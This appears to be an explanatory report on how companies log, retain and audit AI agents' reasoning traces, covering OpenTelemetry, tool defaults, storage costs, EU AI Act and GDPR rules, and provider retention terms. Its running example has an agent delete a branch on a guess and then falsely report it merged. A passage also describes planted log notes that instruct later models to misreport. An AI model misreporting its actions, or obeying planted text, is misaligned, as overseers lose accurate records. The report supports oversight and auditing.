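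Anthropic offers memory files, which Claude can write and read later. As the conversation approaches the clearing threshold, Claude gets an automatic warning and can save what it thinks it will need. These files are useful for continuing a task, but a company shouldn't treat them as the log, because Claude chooses what to save and may leave out the guess about payment-retry.

Search also can't return encrypted reasoning in a usable form. If the harness pastes an encrypted block into a search result instead of sending it back in its original place, the model sees only meaningless characters. An investigator can instead search for the right step, then resend the original conversation up to that point with the question added at the end.

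A false statement in a searchable log can also mislead someone later. If the harness files line 8 under "outcome", a later instance will probably report that payment-retry had been merged. The harness should label that line as the agent's claim and keep it separate from the deletion tool's result.

Outsiders can also plant statements in the log. The last person to change payment-retry might have left a note saying "Operations has approved deletion of this branch". The agent reads the note, the harness logs it with the tool result, and a search returns it months later without showing who wrote it. The later model could tell the company that its operations team approved the deletion. A malicious note could also instruct any model that reads it to report that the branch had been merged.

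Several precautions reduce these risks:

- Only the harness can write to the log. The agent can search it but not change it.
- Each entry names its source: the user, the model, a tool or outside text that a tool retrieved.
- The search tool shows an agent only sessions that its current user is allowed to see.
- The harness logs each search and its results, since the later model's answer depends on them.

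Labels won't stop a model from believing a planted note, but they let a person trace the error to its source.

### What do current tools record?

Many companies will start with the monitoring that comes with their tools. Much of it uses OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does. Its basic unit is the span, a timed record of one operation, such as a request to a model.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* recommends recording the type of operation and the provider in each span, and where possible the model requested, the model that answered, and the token counts. By default, spans should omit the system prompt, the messages and the model's output, because these are often large and sensitive. Tool arguments and results are also optional. For the deletion step, a default record might show that the agent called a model and ran the `delete_branch`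 tool, but not which branches it deleted.

For production systems, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content elsewhere and putting a reference to it in the span. This suits an audit log because a company can give engineers the timings without letting them read every conversation. However, the conventions don't yet define how to write the reference, and they allow tools to shorten messages.

Monitoring systems often save money by keeping only a sample of their records. A company that keeps records of one job in ten has a 10% chance of having the record of the job in which payment-retry disappeared. OpenTelemetry says that software for uploading content should run whether or not the system keeps the span, so developers can keep the content even when the span is discarded.

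The OpenTelemetry standard is poorly suited to encrypted reasoning. In its Python library, the type for reasoning has one text field and no place for an encrypted copy. Developers could use a general-purpose type instead, but the project plans to remove it. OpenTelemetry also has a field for the number of reasoning tokens, which at least shows that the model reasoned and roughly how much. All of this could change, so a log should record which version of the conventions it uses. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the conventions moved to their own repository in June 2026 and had no official release as of 21 August.

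Agent tools differ a good deal in their defaults:

| Tool | Default | What happens to reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Records model and tool inputs and outputs, and sends them to OpenAI | No raw trace, because OpenAI doesn't return one |
| Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent | Sends usage metrics; exports no logs or traces | Nothing exported |
| Claude Code | Exports nothing until someone turns it on, then hides prompts and tool arguments | Removed from exported requests and responses |
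| ReqLLM, a library for calling models | Captures no message content | Text hidden under every setting |

*Codex CLI Observability with OpenTelemetry* (Vaughan, April 2026) describes the Codex defaults. Codex also leaves the user's prompts out of its logs unless the developer sets `log_user_prompt` to true. ReqLLM's rule appears in a proposed change by vasspilka (2026), which adds optional message capture but keeps reasoning text hidden.

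OpenAI's Agents SDK, a library for building agents, records the most by default. Developers can turn off the recording of sensitive content with one setting, and many companies probably will. According to OpenAI, its separate Agents API produces traces only after a turn ends, so an agent five hours into a job has no finished trace yet. OpenAI must also enable exporting before an organisation can download the traces.

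Claude Code can export metrics, events and, optionally, traces. Its events include whether a tool succeeded and whether a person or an automatic rule approved it. Niemi, writing for the search company Elastic, says every event also has a user, a session and a sequence number, so a reviewer can put them in order. The content needs several separate settings:

| Claude Code setting | What it adds |
|---|---|
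| `OTEL_LOG_USER_PROMPTS` | The user's prompts |
| `OTEL_LOG_TOOL_DETAILS` | Tool arguments |
| `OTEL_LOG_TOOL_CONTENT` | Tool inputs and outputs in traces |
| `OTEL_LOG_ASSISTANT_RESPONSES` | The text of Claude's replies |
| `OTEL_LOG_RAW_API_BODIES` | Whole requests and responses, without thinking |

The monitoring company Fiddler warns that Claude's replies appear in the log records but not in the traces, so a company that exports only traces won't have line 8. The last setting may not fully solve this, because LangWatch, another monitoring company, says Claude Code cuts each request or response at 60 KB unless the developer raises the limit. That is about 15,000 tokens at four bytes per token, which a long job quickly exceeds. Claude Code also always removes thinking from these copies.

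Agents built with Anthropic's Agent SDK have the same gaps, because the SDK runs Claude Code and Anthropic says the SDK produces no telemetry of its own. A company that wants the encrypted blocks must save them elsewhere, for example by routing the agent's traffic through its own server and recording the requests and responses there. A harness that can resume an old session must save the session's history somewhere, so an investigator should look for that history before concluding that no record exists.

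### What does storage cost?

A long session might produce 120,000 reasoning tokens. At about four bytes each, that is 480 KB of text. A company that runs 10,000 such sessions a day and keeps the reasoning for 180 days needs:

480 KB × 10,000 × 180 = 864 GB

At an assumed two cents per gigabyte per month, that costs about $17 a month. Generating the reasoning costs $30,000 a day, at an assumed $25 per million output tokens.

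The rest of the log can be much larger, depending on how the company stores it. In the table, each session has 100 requests, and the conversation grows steadily to 200,000 tokens, including the reasoning:

| What the company stores | Per session | After 180 days | Monthly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning as text | 480 KB | 864 GB | $17 |
| The same reasoning, encrypted | About 640 KB | About 1.15 TB | $23 |
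| The whole conversation, each message once | 800 KB | 1.44 TB | $29 |
| Every request in full | About 40 MB | About 72 TB | $1,440 |

Encrypted reasoning takes up more room because providers send it encoded as text, which typically adds about a third to its size. The last row is so large because every request repeats the whole history. A company can avoid most of that repetition by storing each message once. For each request, it can then save an ordered list of the messages included and a hash of the complete request. A reviewer can use the list to reassemble the request and check that its hash matches the saved one.

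Even the most expensive version of the log costs little compared with running the agents. Privacy and security are better reasons than cost to limit the log, because it collects customer data, source code and sometimes passwords in one place.

### Can a reviewer rebuild a step?

A company can test its log before relying on it by choosing a past step and giving the log to someone who didn't work on the job. Without questioning the agent, opening the provider's dashboard or asking a colleague, that person has to produce the text the model read, its stated reason, the action it took and a list of anything the harness or provider removed before the next step.

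The company then checks the answers. The rebuilt request should match the stored hash. Its length in tokens, minus any thinking that Anthropic cleared or dropped, should match the billed input tokens, because Anthropic charges only for the blocks passed to Claude. For the branch example, the code-hosting service should confirm that the agent deleted three branches at the recorded time.

Here is how three kinds of log would do on the deletion step:

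| Question | Default OpenTelemetry record | Full log, hosted model | Full log, open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did the model read? | Not recorded | All of it except the words of line 2 | All of it |
| What reason did it state? | Not recorded | Summary and rationale | Line 5 in full |
| What did it do? | Ran a deletion tool | Deleted three named branches | Deleted three named branches |
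| What did the harness or provider remove? | Not recorded | Complete list | Complete list |

The company should choose some of the steps at random. If the reviewer rebuilds 20 random steps without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, at the 95% confidence level. With 60 steps, that falls to about 5%. The company should also include some difficult cases, such as the first step after a compaction, a change of model or a long break.

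A missing answer should count as a failure even if the reviewer can guess it. Without a record of line 5, for example, a sensible reviewer would probably guess that the agent assumed payment-retry had been merged.

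## What do law and service terms say about keeping reasoning records?

Neither the EU's AI Act nor the frontier-AI laws of California and New York clearly require a company to keep an agent's reasoning traces. The AI Act will require companies to keep automatic logs for some systems for at least six months, but lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether those logs must include reasoning traces. For now, which records are kept depends more on a company's contract with its model provider, and under some contracts the provider stores nothing.

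### The EU's logging rules

The AI Act's logging rules apply only to high-risk systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, such as recruitment, credit scoring and border control. Annex I covers AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

The Act distinguishes the "provider", the company that builds a system, from the "deployer", the organisation that uses it. The provider needn't be the company that made the underlying model. A firm that builds an agent on Claude and uses it under its own name can be both provider and deployer.

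| Article | Who it applies to | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Builder | The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life |
| 19 | Builder | Keep those logs for at least six months, if they are under its control |
| 26(6) | Deployer | Keep the logs the system generates for at least six months, if they are under its control |

The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26* sets a minimum retention period of six months. The period must also suit the system's purpose, and other laws, especially data-protection law, can change it.

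These rules don't apply yet. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. A system already in use when the rules start to apply to it is exempt until its design changes significantly, although builders and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The exemption could matter a lot for agents because companies often replace the model and keep the rest of the software. The amended text doesn't specify whether a new model counts as a significant change.

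### Does a trace count as an "event"?

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires a system to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" (*Article 12*, artificialintelligenceact.eu). The article doesn't mention reasoning. The EU adopted the Act in June 2024, three months before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, so its drafters probably weren't thinking about reasoning traces.

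The best argument for including reasoning traces in the logs is what the logs are for. The system must record events that help people identify risks, monitor the system after its release and check how it operates in use. In the branch example, only line 5 shows that the agent knowingly deletes branches that may not have been merged.

The argument against starts with the ordinary meaning of "event", something that happens at a particular time. A tool call easily fits. The fact that the model reasoned for 6,000 tokens before the call probably fits too, but the words it wrote are harder to call an event. The Act lists the minimum records for one kind of system, which identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical traits. These are the times of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who checked the result. The list doesn't include an account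 of how the system reached its answer.

Published interpretations don't settle whether Article 12 of the EU AI Act covers a model's private reasoning. aai-institute's *Record-Keeping*, a guide for engineers, suggests an inference log that records each run of the model and details about it. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls aren't enough to comply when people and AI share high-risk work. But the gap it describes concerns how people delegate, supervise and correct that work, so the paper supports a broad reading of Article 12 without showing that it covers private reasoning.

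On balance, the wording doesn't clearly cover reasoning traces. The argument for including them is strongest when a trace is the only evidence of a risk, as in the branch example.

Article 26(6) requires deployers to keep the logs that the system automatically generates, and does not limit this to the events that Article 12 requires to be logged. If a company's harness writes traces to its log, a regulator could argue that the company must keep them for six months, even if nobody was required to record them.

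Official guidance could resolve this. The European Commission is due to issue guidelines on the Act's requirements, including Articles 12 and 26. European standards bodies have also been drafting a standard that covers logging, and the international bodies ISO and IEC circulated a draft on AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970, in 2025. A company that follows a harmonised standard, one that the EU has formally recognised for this purpose, is presumed to comply. In July 2026, the EU still described work on its standards as delayed.

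### Explaining a decision to the person affected

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer relies on a high-risk system's output to make a decision about them. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). The right covers the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, except critical infrastructure, and applies only where no other EU law already provides it.

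The article gives people a right to an explanation and doesn't mention logs or traces. A deployer could satisfy it by clearly explaining which information the system used, what it recommended and how a person acted on the recommendation. BEUC, a European consumer group, asks for more in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026). It wants the explanation to contain enough detail, including the specific data used, for people to recognise a violation of their rights. That is a campaigner's position, but it is hard to see how anyone could challenge a decision without some of that detail.

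Article 86 makes it risky for a deployer to have no record of the agent's reasons. If an employee asks why the agent marked their work as abandoned, the company might ask the agent and pass on its answer. An agent that no longer has its reasoning trace may invent a plausible reason, and the company would then give the employee a false explanation.

It is unclear when this right begins. Holistic AI's *Article 113* shows that the amended Act postpones the rules that classify systems as high-risk but leaves Article 86 with the general start date of 2 August 2026. One reading is that people already have the right, because Annex III lists the systems it covers. The more natural reading seems to be that no system is legally high-risk until the classification rules apply in December 2027, since Annex III takes effect through those rules.

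People may already have a similar right under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, if a computer makes a significant decision about them without real human involvement. In a February 2025 case about credit scoring, the EU's highest court ruled that these people are entitled to know the procedure and principles the company actually applied, and that a complicated formula isn't enough. A raw trace of 20,000 tokens might be inadequate for the same reason, although it could help the company write an accurate explanation.

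### California and New York

The American frontier-AI laws apply mainly to companies that develop the largest models, so they wouldn't usually cover a business that only runs an agent.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework. Developers must also publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. One kind of incident is a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. A developer would probably want the model's traces to investigate that, but the law doesn't require it to keep them. SB 53 does require developers to keep the unredacted versions of documents they publish with redactions for five years.

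New York's RAISE Act also centres on safety plans and incident reports, which are due within 72 hours. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025, before later amendments, required developers to keep records of their safety tests in enough detail for others to repeat them. That requirement might have covered reasoning traces from the tests, but it did not apply to a customer's everyday jobs.

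A more general American rule could matter more to the company running the branch agent. Anyone who reasonably expects a lawsuit in federal court must take reasonable steps to preserve relevant electronic records, and a judge can penalise them if they don't. If payment-retry belonged to a client who threatened to sue, the company should stop deleting traces of that job, including any encrypted copies.

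### How long do providers keep reasoning?

The storage periods in service terms are mostly much shorter than six months:

| Arrangement | What the provider keeps | How long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI response objects | The response and its items | 30 days by default |
| OpenAI conversation objects | Messages, tool calls and other items | No 30-day limit |
| Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and their later versions | Prompts and outputs | At least 30 days |
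| Anthropic's batch processing | Submitted jobs | 29 days |
| Claude Managed Agents, which Anthropic hosts | Session transcripts | Until the customer deletes them |
| Claude Code sessions available through Anthropic's Compliance API | Transcripts from users' machines | Six years by default |
| Anything that Anthropic's safety systems flag | Inputs and outputs | Up to two years |

OpenAI may still keep some data when its storage of response objects is switched off. In 2025, it also held separate logs for detecting abuse, for up to 30 days by default.

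Anthropic's *API and data retention* says the company doesn't keep conversation content by default, except for the Fable and Mythos models in the table. But Anthropic's customer console labels 30-day retention "standard". A company that plans to rely on Anthropic keeping a copy, or not keeping one, should check its contract and settings.

Anthropic's *Covered Models* explains why the company retains conversations with Fable and Mythos. Anthropic considers these models capable enough to need extra safeguards, and some misuse shows up only when it examines many requests together. It deletes the conversations automatically after 30 days unless there is a safety investigation or a legal reason to keep them. On Amazon's and Google's own platforms, the retained data stays with the cloud company.

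A company might not know it has the six-year transcripts. They may not help with reasoning, though, because Claude Code receives most traces only as summaries or encrypted blocks. In *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes a related weakness. Most medium-sized companies have retention policies, but they often can't prove that these cover a particular AI system or that anyone knows how to retrieve its logs.

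### What zero data retention does to a trace

Under zero data retention, the provider stores no requests or outputs after processing them, and at Anthropic this can cover thinking too. If the branch agent ran on Opus 5.5 under this arrangement, Anthropic would return line 5 as an encrypted block and store no copy of it, even after later requests that included the block.

The company would have the only copy of the trace, which Anthropic could read but the company could not. If the harness discards the block, line 5 is lost. OpenAI's guide for its o3 and o4-mini models describes the same procedure, in which OpenAI decrypts the reasoning in memory and never writes it to disk.

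Even under zero data retention, Anthropic may keep content that the law requires it to keep or that its safety systems have flagged, and it always keeps the results of its safety classifiers. The arrangement also excludes some features that can't work without storage, such as batch processing and Anthropic's code execution tool, which can hold data for up to 30 days. Anthropic doesn't block customers from using these features, so an engineer could move the branch agent's nightly jobs to batch processing to save money without noticing that Anthropic would then keep a copy of the data for 29 days.

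Zero data retention applies to one organisation at a time, so a company that opens a second account with Anthropic must arrange it again. It isn't normally available for Fable 5.2. To use that model, the company can turn on 30-day retention for a single workspace, a separate area within its account, and leave the others as they are. Two of its agents could then have quite different records if they run in different workspaces.

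Some companies can't let Anthropic hold their data even for 30 days. Anthropic is offering eligible companies temporary zero data retention on the Fable models for internal business applications. It plans to replace this with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a programme starting in autumn 2026 that will let customers keep the monitoring data in cloud storage they control. That could give auditors a longer-lasting record. Anthropic hasn't said whether the record would include raw thinking or whether the customer could read it.

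### Can a customer get the raw trace after an incident?

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to publish a procedure for decrypting a reasoning trace for a customer who has had an incident. Their terms cover how long they store data and when they delete it, but don't promise decryption. A large customer could try to negotiate such a promise, preferably before an incident.

A court could order a provider to hand over traces relevant to a lawsuit, but this would take time, and a copy kept for 30 days might be deleted before anyone filed the case. A customer who discovers a problem should immediately ask the provider in writing to preserve the data.

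A new EU power could also help. It lets the AI Office, which supervises the most capable models, order companies to explain their AI systems and keep all the data the office needs to check compliance. "All data" is broad enough to include traces. A company that ignores the order risks a fine. The power mainly covers systems whose builder also made the model or belongs to the same corporate group, along with AI in very large online platforms and search engines, so it could apply to an agent that Anthropic built on Claude. If the branch company built its own agent on Claude, national authorities would normally supervise it instead.

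A retention order can't bring back a trace that the provider has already deleted. The regulator can also use the information only to enforce the Act, so the customer might never see it.

### Why a company may have to delete traces

A trace can contain private material that appears nowhere else. Suppose a programmer called Ana was the last person to work on payment-retry, and the agent had access to the staff calendar. The agent might write in its trace, "Ana has been on sick leave since May, so she has probably abandoned this branch." Her illness is health data, which the GDPR protects more strictly than most personal data. The guess that she abandoned her work is also personal data, because EU law treats opinions about a person as information about them.

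Three GDPR rules pull against keeping that trace.

Under the principle of storage limitation, a company may keep personal data in identifiable form only as long as it needs the data for a stated purpose. The possibility that it might want to question the agent one day is a weak reason for keeping everything indefinitely. Keeping traces for six months to investigate harmful actions is much easier to defend, especially if few people can read them.

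Ana can ask for a copy of her data. If the agent runs on an open-weight model, the company can search its traces for her name. If the trace is encrypted, the company can't tell whether it mentions her, and searching the visible conversation wouldn't find the remark about her sick leave.

This gives the company an argument for obtaining the raw text. When developers use its models directly, Anthropic usually acts as a data processor, handling personal data on the customer's behalf. The GDPR requires processors to help their customers answer access requests, as far as possible. The company could send Anthropic the encrypted blocks and ask what they contain about Ana. Anthropic could reply that disclosing raw reasoning would expose its trade secrets, which the GDPR also protects to some extent. No court appears to have decided such a case. Even if the company won, it might get only the sentences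 about Ana, not the statement that the merge was unconfirmed.

**Erasure.** Ana can also ask the company to delete the remark. The company can refuse if EU or national law requires it to keep the data, or if it needs the data for a legal claim. If traces count as "events" under Article 12 of the AI Act, they are part of the log the Act requires, and the company has a clear reason to keep them for six months. Otherwise, it has to justify keeping them some other way, which is harder when the trace contains health data.

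The company can reduce the problem by not giving the agent personal data it doesn't need. The agent didn't need the staff calendar to check whether a branch had been merged.

### The ChatGPT preservation order

A 2025 dispute showed that a court can override a provider's deletion policy and its users' wishes. The New York Times and other publishers were suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. They argued that ChatGPT conversations might show the model reproducing their articles, and that OpenAI was destroying this evidence by deleting old chats.

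On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all "output log data" that it would otherwise delete. The order explicitly included data that users had asked OpenAI to delete or that privacy laws might require it to delete. OpenAI normally erased chats within 30 days of users deleting them.

OpenAI objected that the order was far too broad and would force it to break its privacy promises to people who had nothing to do with the lawsuit. The publishers, like auditors who need reasoning traces, couldn't know which records mattered until someone had searched them, and by then any deleted ones would be gone.

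The order affected most ChatGPT users and developers who used OpenAI's models through its API. OpenAI said the order didn't affect business customers with zero data retention, because it had no stored copies of their conversations. The duty to save new data ended on 26 September 2025, under an agreement the judge approved in October, but OpenAI had to keep data it had already set aside.

US and EU law conflicted over European users' data. The GDPR lets a company refuse an erasure request because of a legal obligation, but only if the obligation comes from EU or member state law. An American court order doesn't qualify on its own, so obeying either the order or the GDPR could put a company in breach of the other.

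The order also didn't specify whether "output log data" included hidden reasoning. If OpenAI stored that reasoning alongside the visible answers, there was a reasonable argument for preserving it, but users couldn't have checked whether OpenAI had preserved it.

### If the branch agent were high-risk

An agent that tidies code wouldn't normally be high-risk under the EU AI Act, because Annex III doesn't list software maintenance. But a company in the EU might buy the agent from a vendor and also use it to report which programmers leave work unfinished. If managers use those reports in annual reviews, the agent could count as high-risk, because Annex III includes systems for evaluating employees' performance.

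The company starts using the agent in January 2028, after the new rules apply. On 1 March, the agent deletes payment-retry and reports that Ana abandoned it. The company must keep the agent's logs of that job until at least 1 September:

| Record | Must the company keep it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Times, instruction and branch list (lines 1 and 4) | Very probably, if the agent logs them | They show what the agent had to work with |
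| Deletion command and result (lines 6 and 7) | Yes, if the agent logs them | They are clearly events |
| Visible answer (line 8) and the report about Ana | Very probably, if the agent logs them | They are outputs that people relied on |
| Readable trace or summary in the agent's log (line 5) | Arguably | The system generated it automatically, but it may not be an event |
| Encrypted copy of line 5 | Arguably | The company controls the copy, even though it can't read it |
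| Raw trace on the model provider's servers | No | The company doesn't control it |

The deployer has to keep what the system records. If the vendor's agent doesn't log deletions, the company has no record of them to keep, and the vendor has probably broken Article 12. The company should therefore check what the agent logs before buying it. If the company had built the agent itself, it would be responsible for both the logging and the storage.

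OpenAI's default storage wouldn't be enough, because a response object from 1 March would expire on 31 March, five months too early. Zero data retention is compatible with the AI Act, but the company would have to save everything itself.

As a deployer, the company would also have to tell its staff and their representatives about the agent before using it, assign competent people to oversee it and monitor how it works. If the company had reason to think that the agent posed a risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it would have to stop using the agent and tell the vendor and the authorities. One lost branch probably wouldn't be such a risk, but repeatedly marking people on sick leave as having abandoned their work could well be one, because it might amount to discrimination.

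If Ana lost a promotion over the report, she could ask for an explanation under Article 86. An honest answer would be that the agent treated four months without changes as a sign of abandoned work, that it didn't have the branch's merge status, and that her manager relied on its report. But if the trace also mentioned her sick leave, an explanation based only on the visible record would omit what may have been the most important fact.

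This company's safest course would be to keep the readable summary and the encrypted block with the rest of the log for six months, restrict who can open them, and then delete them unless there is a complaint or an investigation. If Ana complained in August, the company would have to suspend the deletion before 1 September.
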